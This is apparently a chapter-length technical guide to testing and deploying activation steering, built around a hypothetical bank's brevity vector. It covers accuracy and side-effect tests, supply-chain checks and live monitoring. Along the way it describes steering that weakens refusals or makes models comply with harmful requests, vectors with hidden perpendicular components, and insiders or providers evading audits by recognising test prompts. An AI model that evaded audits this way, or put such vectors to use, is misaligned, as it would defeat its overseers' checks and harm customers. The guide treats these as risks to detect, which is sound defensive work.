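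The researchers tested one tool at its default strength, and a lower strength might have done less harm. Other studies found smaller losses. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along directions for moral concepts and gave them the same 2,000 MMLU questions each time. Within its main range of strengths, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 points. Li and colleagues' 2026 study of personality vectors found that MMLU scores changed by at most 3.2 points in four models, but by as much as 8.5 and 12.3 points in the other two. *MetaSteer* (2026), which steers through a small trained add-on to the model, reports a largest drop of 1.51 points on TruthfulQA.

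The scoring method may explain part of the contrast. The *MetaSteer* test compared the probabilities the model gave to ready-made answers, so the model didn't write anything. In the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning, and steering could disturb every sentence.

SteerScope scores answers both ways. For MMLU and TruthfulQA, Yang and colleagues compared probabilities on 20 questions for each of 500 concepts. For mathematics, they had models write out solutions to the easiest problems in the MATH collection, 20 for each of 50 concepts, and counted only exact answers as correct. Some steering methods did better than the main prompting baseline on particular abilities. These results are reliable as averages over many vectors, but with 20 questions per vector, one changed answer moves a vector's score by five percentage points.

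Yang and colleagues also suggest that damage from steering can go unnoticed in weak models. A small model that already fails the harder questions has little accuracy left to lose on them. The question bank should therefore include many difficult questions that the assistant usually answers correctly without steering.

Steering can make answers less accurate, even when it is meant to make them safer or more accurate. *SteeringControl* (2025) cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which steering a model's refusals lowered its TruthfulQA scores. *HACK* (2025) reports that steering the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reduce hallucinations lowered its factual accuracy enough to cancel the benefit. Steering attention heads instead did the least harm. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues that many papers either don't measure such losses or measure them in ways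 that understate them.

None of these experiments tested steering on real medical, legal or programming work. MMLU includes questions on medicine, law and computer science, but three exam questions per subject can't show whether a steered model gives safe advice about a drug dose. Deployers in these fields need to build their own tests.

### A correctness test for the deployer's own task

The bank can build its test from five checks.

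| Check | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | "What does it cost to use my card in Japan?" | A wrong figure or a missing condition |
| Missing information | "Why did you turn down my loan?" when the assistant can't see the file | An invented reason |
| Supplied documents | A question about an attached fee schedule | A claim that the schedule contradicts or doesn't support |
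| Confidence | Any question with a known answer | A wrong answer in confident words |
| Code | A script that adds up a month's card fees | A wrong total, even if the script runs |

For the first check, staff should write down the correct answer to each question, including any essential conditions, before they see either model's answers. They should then sort the models' answers into correct, incomplete, wrong, declined and unreadable. They should keep the last four separate because the type of failure helps them decide what to fix. Unreadable answers suggest that the strength is too high, while fluent errors suggest a problem with the vector or its examples.

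The bank should compare the steered and unsteered answers question by question. If steering makes 40 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong, the number of correct answers doesn't change, but 40 customers get new errors. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found several datasets in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

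Each question with missing information needs a partner that supplies the information, because otherwise an assistant could pass by declining everything. *AmbiSteer* shows the problem in models that answer questions about images. When a photograph shows several men, "What is the man holding?" needs a clarifying question. Steering alone rarely produced one. In one model, a prompt alone produced clarifying questions for 44 per cent of ambiguous questions, and adding steering raised this to 92 per cent. But the combination also made models ask for clarification, or list several possible answers, when the question was already clear. Using a classifier to predict which questions were ambiguous, and reversing the steering for the others, raised the share of inputs handled properly from 59 to 77 per cent on average across three models.

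In the document check, some documents should contain invented figures, such as a card fee of 2.4 per cent. If the assistant replies with the bank's real fee of 3 per cent, it has relied on what it learned earlier instead of the document. Reviewers should split each answer into claims and look for support for each one. They should also look for omissions, since Huan and colleagues found separate steering directions for stating falsehoods and for leaving out important facts. A brevity vector could make the assistant omit facts even if no one intends to deceive.

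Confidence needs its own check because steering can change how certain an answer sounds without changing whether it is right. Suppose the unsteered assistant gives 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong. It sounds certain in 400 answers, of which 12 are wrong. With a reassurance vector added, the assistant still gives 80 wrong answers, but it now sounds certain in 900 answers, of which 72 are wrong. Accuracy is still 92 per cent, but customers receive six times as many confident wrong answers.

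The deployer should run the model's code against tests with known results, on a machine without access to customer data. A steered model could write a script that looks professional and runs without an error message but applies a fee twice. The tests should include unusual cases, such as a month with no payments or a refund larger than the fee. Passing them doesn't show that the code is secure, so a person still has to review code that handles money or passwords.

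### Why each category needs its own pass mark

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious failure. For example, *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) checked general ability with the first five MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects. If a steering vector made the model answer every question in one subject wrong, the average would fall by at most 1/57, or about 1.75 percentage points.

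*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found, in a study of social bias, that steering fine-tuned models against stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Averaging hid this damage in the overall measures.

Suppose the bank tests its brevity vector on 1,000 questions with known answers. The figures are invented.

| Category | Questions | Correct, unsteered | Correct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
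| Branches and opening hours | 300 | 288 (96%) | 291 (97%) |
| Cards and everyday payments | 350 | 329 (94%) | 332 (95%) |
| Fees and exchange rates | 200 | 180 (90%) | 178 (89%) |
| Mortgages and loans | 100 | 84 (84%) | 83 (83%) |
| Payments the customer doesn't recognise | 50 | 46 (92%) | 35 (70%) |
| All questions | 1,000 | 927 (92.7%) | 919 (91.9%) |

Average accuracy falls by 0.8 points. If 34 answers became wrong and 26 became right, the upper 95 per cent bound on the fall is about 2.1 points. That is below the bank's three-point limit, so the vector passes.

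But the assistant now gives wrong answers to almost a third of the customers who may be victims of fraud. The bank meant to switch steering off for fraud cases, but many of these customers write only "What's this £60 payment?", so the software leaves steering on. The short answers explain how refunds work but leave out the advice to freeze the card. In this category, 12 answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right, a split that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.003).

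The average misses this because the category makes up only 5 per cent of the test. A fall of d points in a category with share w lowers the average by w × d, so a three-point limit on the average allows a fall of

3 / 0.05 = 60 points

in this category if nothing else changes. Accuracy on unrecognised payments could drop from 92 to 32 per cent and the vector would still meet the limit. Giving these questions more weight would help, but better answers about opening hours could still make up for missing fraud advice.

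The bank should therefore limit the fall in accuracy and set a minimum accuracy for each category, much as it does for unsafe replies. It could require at least 90 per cent for questions about unrecognised payments and accept less where a mistake only means that the customer has to send a second message.

Fifty questions are too few to check whether the assistant meets the 90 per cent minimum. Even the unsteered version, which answered 46 correctly, could have a true accuracy as low as about 83 per cent. If its true accuracy were 95 per cent, the bank would need about 200 questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it exceeds 90 per cent. If neither version passes, the bank should send these customers to a member of staff.

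## Finding side effects nobody listed

The bank has tested refusals, style and correctness because somebody thought steering might affect them. Its brevity vector could also change something nobody thought of. The assistant might stop asking which account a customer means, or stop mentioning that a transfer can't be reversed. The bank can look for such changes with two methods that Ong and colleagues tried. It can score steered answers on a long list of behaviours, or try to predict from the model's activations which behaviours will change.

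### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, citing sources and asking clarifying questions. The list covered general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in three open-weight models (Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion). A vector counted as working only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for in the intended direction. Behaviours whose vectors failed this test stayed on the list of possible side effects.

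A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives it a chance to. A request for a poem reveals nothing about how the model would treat a dangerous question. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and requests that sound harmful. The model answered each prompt four times at each of five strengths. That makes at most

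67 × 96 × 5 × 4 = 128,640

answers per model, and about 128,000 in practice. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each vector, the researchers used the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed readable. They fitted a straight line to the scores for each behaviour and recorded how far the line rose or fell across that range. The range ran from negative to positive strengths, so a deployer who steers in only one direction from zero should expect roughly half the reported change.

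| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs of steered and measured behaviour | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

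These counts are already corrected for the thousands of tests involved. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the results.

Some of the strongest effects would be hard to guess. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points, and steering towards more secure code raised it by 0.92. Steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 and the use of examples by 0.92. The drop in initiative should worry the bank, because a warning that a transfer is irreversible is often unrequested.

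### One pattern behind most of the change

A single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in the side effects in all three models. It ranges from answers with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation to answers that are punchy and minimal. Many vectors push the model toward one end or the other, whatever their names.

The pattern of side effects remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted every score for answer length, to check whether the judge was just giving longer answers higher scores. A simple model based on length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the variation in the side effects. In answers from unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6 to 10 per cent of the variance, so steering itself seems to make these behaviours change together.

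A brevity vector probably lies close to this pattern, so the bank can roughly predict its other effects. But the pattern is a poor guide to individual side effects, because 43 to 50 per cent of the significant ones came mostly from outside it. Most of the change in the core safety behaviours also came from outside the pattern in the two Gemma models, but from within it in Qwen. A bank that tested only for missing examples and suggestions could therefore miss a change in refusals.

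### Why comparing vectors fails

The easiest way to predict a side effect is to compare the steering vector with a vector for the behaviour at risk. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length one. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for perpendicular directions. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and requires no test prompts.

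One problem is that similarity is symmetric:

similarity(a, b) = similarity(b, a)

Side effects between two behaviours often aren't symmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. A stricter retest confirmed 174 of the 182 such pairs it covered.

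A symmetric measure must get one of the two signs wrong in a pair like this, so asymmetry alone would explain errors on only 9 to 13 per cent of the effects in these mutually significant pairs. Similarity did much worse than that would suggest. On behaviours not used to fit the prediction, plain similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23 per cent. Which version worked best depended on the model, and a deployer could find that out only by measuring the side effects first.

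The most important version of this check for safety measures similarity to the refusal direction, but researchers disagree about whether that similarity explains changes in refusals. Li and colleagues attribute the changes they found in harmful compliance to overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that overlap and the measured effect on refusals. Their estimates for the three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals were only 0.06 to 0.19.

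Both findings could be right, because the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers, often to adversarial prompts. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused across their six sets of prompts, which they say does not test resistance to adversarial prompts. A vector that overlaps with refusal might have little effect on ordinary conversations and still weaken the model against a disguised request.

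Overlap with one refusal direction can't fully explain the damage, because removing that direction from the vectors repaired only part of it. Li and Kasneci point to evidence that several independent directions control refusal, so a vector that doesn't overlap with the standard direction could still disturb another.

Other studies also suggest that similarity helps a little in predicting side effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that similarity predicted effects between behaviours significantly but only modestly. In a favourable case from *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.601. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, as the correlation would suggest, but this effect was only 18 per cent as large as the intended one.

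Side effects are more dangerous for a deployer when they occur between traits whose vectors have low similarity. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference. No two vectors had a similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait still changed others. Tests should therefore cover behaviours with low similarity to the steered trait as well as those with high similarity.

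### How a forecast works

Ong and colleagues tried to improve on similarity by estimating what later layers do to the vector. Their method uses only answers from the unsteered model (1,288 to 2,039 per model) and has four steps.

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary prompts. Record its activations at the layer where the steering would happen and at another layer four or five layers later. Have a judge model score the answers for every behaviour on the list.
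2. For each behaviour, train a probe, r. This is a list of numbers whose dot product with the later activation estimates the judge's score.
3. Fit a grid of numbers, W, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. It approximates the layers in between.
4. Multiply the steering vector v by W to estimate what the added vector becomes by the later layer, then take the dot product with the probe:

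forecast = ⟨Wv, r⟩

A positive forecast means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one means that it should weaken it.

An example with two-number activations shows how the forecast can contradict the similarity check. Let v = (1, 0) be a steering vector for brevity and r = (0.6, 0.8) a probe for warning customers about risks. Both have length one, so their similarity is

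1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6,

which suggests that shorter answers will contain more warnings. Now suppose that W has the rows (0.5, 0) and (−1, 1). To multiply v by W, take the dot product of v with each row:

Wv = (0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0, −1 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (0.5, −1)

The later layers have halved the push along the first number and added a push down on the second. The forecast is

0.5 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5,

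so the brevity vector should make warnings rarer.

The same numbers can produce asymmetric effects. Suppose the bank steers towards warnings with the vector (0.6, 0.8) and detects brevity with the probe (1, 0). The similarity is still 0.6, but W turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.3, 0.2), so the forecast is +0.3. Steering towards warnings therefore strengthens brevity, even though steering towards brevity weakens warnings.

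The forecast also requires only a probe for the behaviour at risk, not a steering vector. This is useful because some behaviours are easy to recognise in a model's activations but hard to steer.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers tested the forecasts on vectors whose measured side effects they had held back. They flagged the 10 per cent of side effects with the largest forecasts and checked whether each behaviour had become stronger or weaker as predicted. The predicted direction was correct in 68 per cent of flagged cases for the smaller Gemma model, 78 per cent for the larger one and 71 per cent for Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct in 50 to 58 per cent of cases.

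The forecast did not clearly beat plain similarity, which scored 66, 75 and 67 per cent on the cases it flagged. The differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking behaviours from most strengthened to most weakened. The next table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for a new vector, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

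| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the results of the most similar vector already tested | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes recognised reliably, between 37 and 46 of the 67. Across all 67, the forecast's correlations fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. Most of the remaining error came from the probes rather than W, which suggests that better probes would help more than a better model of the layers.

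The forecast is weak at finding the largest side effects. The tenth of the list it flagged contained only 18 to 23 per cent of them, compared with about 10 per cent for a tenth picked at random. Flagging half of the list raised the share to between 62 and 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at random. The forecast got the direction right for 90 to 97 per cent of the large effects in the flagged tenth and 85 to 88 per cent of those in the flagged half.

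A much simpler method found more of the large side effects than the forecast did. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, so the researchers ranked behaviours by their average change under other vectors. Of the five highest-ranked behaviours, 42 to 54 per cent were among the largest side effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for the forecast. The bank can use this method only if it has already measured the side effects of other vectors on the same model, which is a good reason to keep every test result, including those for rejected vectors.

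Neither method predicts side effects in units that the bank can compare with its limits. A forecast might rank false refusals above missing examples, but the bank can't tell from it whether false refusals will rise by one percentage point or six.

The scores also may not measure the behaviours accurately. Ong and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings for 15 behaviours, including those with the strongest effects, using 20 answers for each. Only four behaviours reached the correlation of 0.70 they had set in advance as a pass: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. One of the researchers produced all the human ratings by correcting drafts from a language model.

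A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.93), but two language models can make the same mistakes. Initiative, which appears in several of the strongest effects, wasn't among the four behaviours that passed. The effects recurred on separate sets of prompts, which is strong evidence that steering changes many things at once, but it is less certain what a person would call each change.

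### Side effects across areas of safety

Many of the 67 behaviours concern how helpful an answer is. *SteeringSafety* gives a better idea of side effects that could embarrass a deployer or harm its users. Its 17 datasets cover harmful requests, social bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. It steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods, to make them comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured how this affected the other behaviours.

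They summarised the unintended changes in a figure called entanglement. To calculate it, they squared the change on each dataset that they weren't steering, averaged the squares and took the square root. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses, but the result still doesn't show where the change occurred. An entanglement of 10 points could mean that all of 16 datasets moved by 10 points, or that one moved by 40 and the others not at all, because

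√(40² / 16) = 10.

The researchers therefore also reported each dataset separately, and those results are more useful to a deployer.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The social behaviours were flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. In the worst case, performance on one of them fell by 76 per cent. The average side effect on reasoning questions stayed below 2 per cent. A deployer who checked only exam scores, as many researchers do, would have checked the area least likely to change.

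Some effects went in different directions in different models. Steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B choose left-leaning opinions more often and Llama 3.1 8B choose right-leaning ones more often. The direction could also depend on the steering method. Steering Llama against inventing facts also reduced contradictions of supplied documents with one method, but increased them with another. The bank therefore can't rely on a side-effect report for another model, or even for the same model with a different kind of vector.

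Raj reached a related conclusion with a stricter procedure. He chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested the same settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still had its intended effect and the lower confidence bound for every benchmark stayed within the limit. At the one-point limit, 37.5 per cent of settings passed, compared with 72.7 per cent at three points and 76.8 per cent at five.

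Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to noise. If steering changed the outcome on 5 per cent of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, so even a harmless setting could easily fail. But Raj also found that settings within the limits on the three benchmarks could still damage abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover. Adding more questions from the same benchmarks would not have revealed that damage.

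### Vectors designed to do less damage

Several researchers have tried to remove side effects from the steering itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least disruptive way to move an activation a chosen distance towards the target. They define collateral damage as

(h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h),

where h′ − h is the change to the activation and Σ is a table that records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction, and which directions it uses together. A change along a heavily used direction costs more. Suppose two interventions reach the target equally well, but each also shifts the activation by 0.2 in some other direction. If the first of these directions has a weight of 9 and the other a weight of 1, the damage is 9 × 0.2² = 0.36 in one case and 0.04 in the other. The method, called COAST, would pick the intervention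 with 0.04. It also keeps the activation's length unchanged.

The researchers tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests and measuring their accuracy on six small benchmarks. At equal compliance, accuracy was up to 20 per cent better with COAST than with plain addition. However, a simpler method that rotates the activation towards the target, also without changing its length, came within about 0.3 percentage points of COAST's average accuracy in every model, and each method scored higher in two of the four. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, not from weighing the directions.

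In one model, collateral damage correlated with accuracy on every benchmark, with coefficients stronger than −0.9. Steering strength could account for much of this, because the comparison included many strengths, and stronger steering would raise the damage and lower accuracy even if the formula captured nothing else. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test flattery, false refusals or most of the other behaviours that *SteeringSafety* found vulnerable. A lower damage score is a reason to prefer one vector over another, but it doesn't show that either is safe.

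Another approach is to make the vectors perpendicular, so that their similarity is zero. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, did this for the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. The table compares the intended change with the largest change in any other trait, before and after the correction. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 5, and each figure is the difference between the scores when steering up and when steering down.

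| Steered trait and model | Intended change, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended change, perpendicular | Largest side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, Llama 3 8B | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Agreeableness, Llama 3 8B | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, +2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |
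| Extraversion, Ministral 8B | 3.1 | Agreeableness, +3.3 | 3.3 | Agreeableness, +3.0 |

The side effects remained about as large as the intended changes. Some of this may come from the judge, since an answer that sounds open and friendly also sounds less anxious. Fluency also appeared to suffer. Llama scored about 4.4 for fluency when steered towards openness, compared with 5.0 for the original vectors in an earlier paper.

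The two-number example shows why perpendicular vectors can still interfere. The brevity vector (1, 0) is perpendicular to a probe (0, 1), so their similarity is zero. But W turns the brevity vector into (0.5, −1), and its dot product with the probe gives a forecast of −1. The correction removes overlap only at the layer where steering happens, so later layers can reintroduce it.

Li and Kasneci's search for the most damaging part of a vector worked better. But it needs examples of the harm it is meant to prevent, so it can't remove a side effect nobody has noticed.

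*SteeringSafety* tested two safeguards that don't require such examples. One discards any setting that greatly alters the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without it, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The other, conditional steering, often reduced entanglement without weakening the intended effect. It worked badly for steering against bias, probably because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition. Even with conditional steering, reducing hallucination in Llama made the model more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Both safeguards are worth using, but the bank would still have to run all its tests.

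### Ordering the tests

Forecasts are most useful for finding a bad vector early. The bank should first write a long list of behaviours, starting with a published one such as that of Ong and colleagues and adding its own, such as warning customers about irreversible transfers. Staff should also read about 100 pairs of steered and unsteered answers without a checklist and describe any differences. If a change appears in 3 per cent of answers, the chance that the sample contains at least one example is

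1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

although the readers still have to notice it. Any difference that recurs should go on the list, and the bank should measure it on new prompts.

Tests for refusals, false agreement and wrong answers come first, whatever the forecast, because mistakes in these areas can do serious harm. Tests for behaviours that changed under earlier vectors on the same model come next. The remaining tests can follow in order of their forecasts, but a test can move up if the vector for its behaviour is very similar to the steering vector.

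This order saves time when a vector is bad. About 30 per cent of the five behaviours with the largest forecasts turned out to be among the largest side effects, compared with 10 per cent for behaviours picked at random. If the five are independent, the chance of finding at least one large side effect in the first five tests is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

with the forecast and 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 without it. Once a test shows that the vector breaks a limit, the bank can stop, rebuild the vector and start again.

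A vector that passes the early tests still has to pass the rest. Suppose the list has 60 behaviours and the vector greatly changes six of them. If the bank tested only the 30 behaviours with the largest forecasts, it would find about four of the six, and customers would discover the other two.

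## Controlling and monitoring a steered model in use

Suppose the bank rebuilds its brevity vector from better examples, and the new version passes every test at strength 4. Those results apply only to the exact system it tested, so the bank now has to keep that system unchanged, keep unapproved vectors out, and find out quickly if customers start getting different answers anyway.

### The launch record

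At launch, the bank should write down everything that could alter the effect of steering.

| Item | The bank's entry | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights, numerical precision and serving software | Make the vector push harder, or in a less suitable direction |
| Vector | The file, the example texts and the method used to build it | Affect different behaviours |
| Layer and positions | Layer 14, answer tokens only | Produce different side effects in later layers |
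| Strength | 4, with the vector scaled to length one | Raise false refusals, as strength 6 did in the sweep |
| Conditions | On for opening hours and card limits, off for fraud and bereavement | Shorten answers that need detail |
| Surroundings | System prompts, languages and sampling settings | Weaken or exaggerate the effect |

The record should also hold the test results, including those for rejected settings, and the name of the person who approved the launch.

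A model update can make old test results invalid. Suppose activations at layer 14 have an average length of 40, so a push of length 4 is a tenth of the average. If the average is 20 in the updated model, the same push is a fifth of it, even though the vector and strength haven't changed. The bank would have to repeat the sweep and all the tests. After a change to the system prompt, it might need to run only the tests that use the new prompt. If a security update is urgent, the bank can run the updated model unsteered until the tests are finished, provided the unsteered version is safe to use.

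Software developers already keep similar records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, whose records include who built a program, the instructions and parameters they used, and a digital fingerprint of each component. A list of components alone is not enough. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the standard lists don't record which tools produced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

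### Weaknesses in steering software

Much of the software for steering lacks basic protections. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source tools for building, sharing or applying steering vectors, including repeng, EasySteer and the control vectors in llama.cpp. They report three weaknesses in this group:

- The tools lack digital signatures and fingerprint checks, so a user can't confirm who made a vector or whether somebody has altered it.
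- Steering plugins run with the highest privileges and can read and change the residual stream at any layer.
- The tools don't keep logs that an auditor could check, or watch for unusual activations while the model runs.

Steering software needs some access to a model's activations, because it has to change them. But a downloaded vector needs no privileges of its own, because the deployer's software can read the numbers from the file and add them only at the approved layer.

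### Keeping unapproved vectors out

The file format is the easiest weakness to fix. Yan and colleagues found that most steering plugins use formats from the pickle family, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file, and that sharing platforms' scans rarely stop such code. The bank should accept only formats that store plain numbers, such as safetensors. This protects the bank's computers, but a file of plain numbers can still contain a vector that makes the model wrongly refuse customers' requests.

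A digital signature confirms who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that these guarantees don't automatically survive when a file passes through mirrors, company proxies or other hosts. The bank should therefore do its own signature check when it loads the vector. A valid signature also doesn't show which site supplied the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file signed with Sigstore, a popular signing service, carries the same signature wherever its publisher uploads it. Most importantly, a signature doesn't show that a vector is harmless, since a supplier can properly sign one that favours a sponsor's products.

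The bank should also restrict who can load vectors. The serving software could accept only files whose fingerprints match the launch record, and any change to that record could require approval from two people. This would stop a single employee from adding a vector through the normal route, but not an administrator who can remove the check from the software or a company whose managers want a harmful vector.

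For every answer, the software should log the vector's fingerprint, the layer, the strength and whether the steering condition was met. The engineers who run the service should not be able to edit these logs. The logs show that a vector was active, but not how it changed the answer. Somebody who alters the software could also leave a second vector out of them. The bank can look for one by running a few prompts on the live system and on a clean copy with the approved vector, then comparing the activations. Any difference beyond small rounding errors needs an explanation. This check would still miss a vector that those prompts don't trigger.

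The strongest control is to rebuild the vector from example texts that staff have inspected. If a supplier provides both the texts and a vector, the two versions should match almost exactly. Suppose the supplier has added a hidden component, perpendicular to the honest vector and 30 per cent as long. The cosine similarity between the supplied and rebuilt vectors is

1 / √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96,

which sounds high but should fail the check. The bank should use its own rebuilt vector in any case. Rebuilding doesn't help if the texts themselves carry the unwanted effect, since staff may not notice a faint pattern spread over hundreds of harmless-looking examples. The rebuilt vector therefore needs the same behavioural tests as any other.

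### Watching the live service

Every day, the bank should run a fixed set of test prompts with random sampling turned off. The set needs both prompts that switch steering on and prompts that leave it off. The answers should match those at launch, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

An insider who knows the test prompts could turn off a hidden steering vector for them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could similarly evade an outside audit by recognising unusual queries and sending them to the original model. The bank should keep some test prompts secret and submit them through the app its customers use.

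Fixed prompts don't show how steering affects new kinds of questions. The bank can take a random sample of the day's messages, generate a second answer to each with steering off, and compare the pairs. Customers never see the second answer, and generating it must not move real money. In a long conversation, the earlier answers came from the steered model, so this comparison measures only the vector's effect on the latest answer.

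Replays also help find the cause of an alarm. If a new scam is spreading, customers may send more messages that sound suspicious, and refusals will rise in both the steered and unsteered answers. If refusals rise only in the steered answers, the vector is the more likely cause.

Changing a model while it runs can cause unexpected failures. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its original, hidden safeguards for Claude Fable 5 caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic calls the method "runtime modification", which could mean steering or something else.

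### Setting an alarm

Suppose a judge model checks a random sample of 1,000 replies a day and normally labels 4 per cent of them, or 40, as refusals. If the replies are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2.

An alarm three standard deviations above the average would go off above

40 + 3 × 6.2 = 58.6,

or at 59 refusals. Chance alone would set it off about once a year. The bank can also check the weekly total. In 7,000 replies it expects 280 refusals, and the same rule gives an alarm at 330.

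| True refusal rate | Chance of a daily alarm | Chance of a weekly alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (normal) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 11% | 87% |
| 6% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 9% (strength 6 by mistake) | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The daily alarm would catch a serious configuration error at once, while the weekly one would catch a smaller rise that the daily alarm usually misses.

Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, so the bank should measure the daily standard deviation in its first weeks. If it is 9, the threshold rises to 67.

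Researchers who monitor many services need much wider margins. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 commercial endpoints (connections through which programs send requests to a model) every hour for more than four months. It reported a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also above 1.0. The second condition filtered out small shifts. With a threshold of three standard deviations, 120 days of independent, normally distributed readings would produce about

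189 × 24 × 120 × 0.00135 ≈ 735

false alarms. A running average also has a weakness, because it rises along with a slow increase in refusals. The bank should therefore keep comparing its results with those from launch.

The style alarm should go off when short answers become either too rare or too common. If 79 per cent of answers normally have 80 words or fewer, the same rule triggers an alarm when fewer than 752 or more than 828 answers in 1,000 are that short. Every day, staff should check accuracy on the fixed questions with known answers and on a sample of live replies from each category. If they confirm even one failure to tell a fraud victim to freeze a card, they should switch steering off for that topic.

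### Switching steering off

The engineer on duty should be able to set the steering strength to zero without asking for approval. Switching steering back on should require sign-off from the person who approved the launch.

Steering can still influence new answers after its strength drops to zero. Serving software saves time by storing the results of calculations on earlier tokens and reusing them, including any made with steering on. The bank has to clear these results and recalculate them with steering off. The short answers already in the conversation may also lead the model to keep writing short ones, so customers with urgent problems may need a fresh conversation or a member of staff.

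The bank should practise the procedure on a copy of the service, before launch and regularly afterwards. It should time how long the change takes to reach every server, then run the fixed prompts and confirm that the answers match the unsteered baseline.

### Whether outsiders can detect a change

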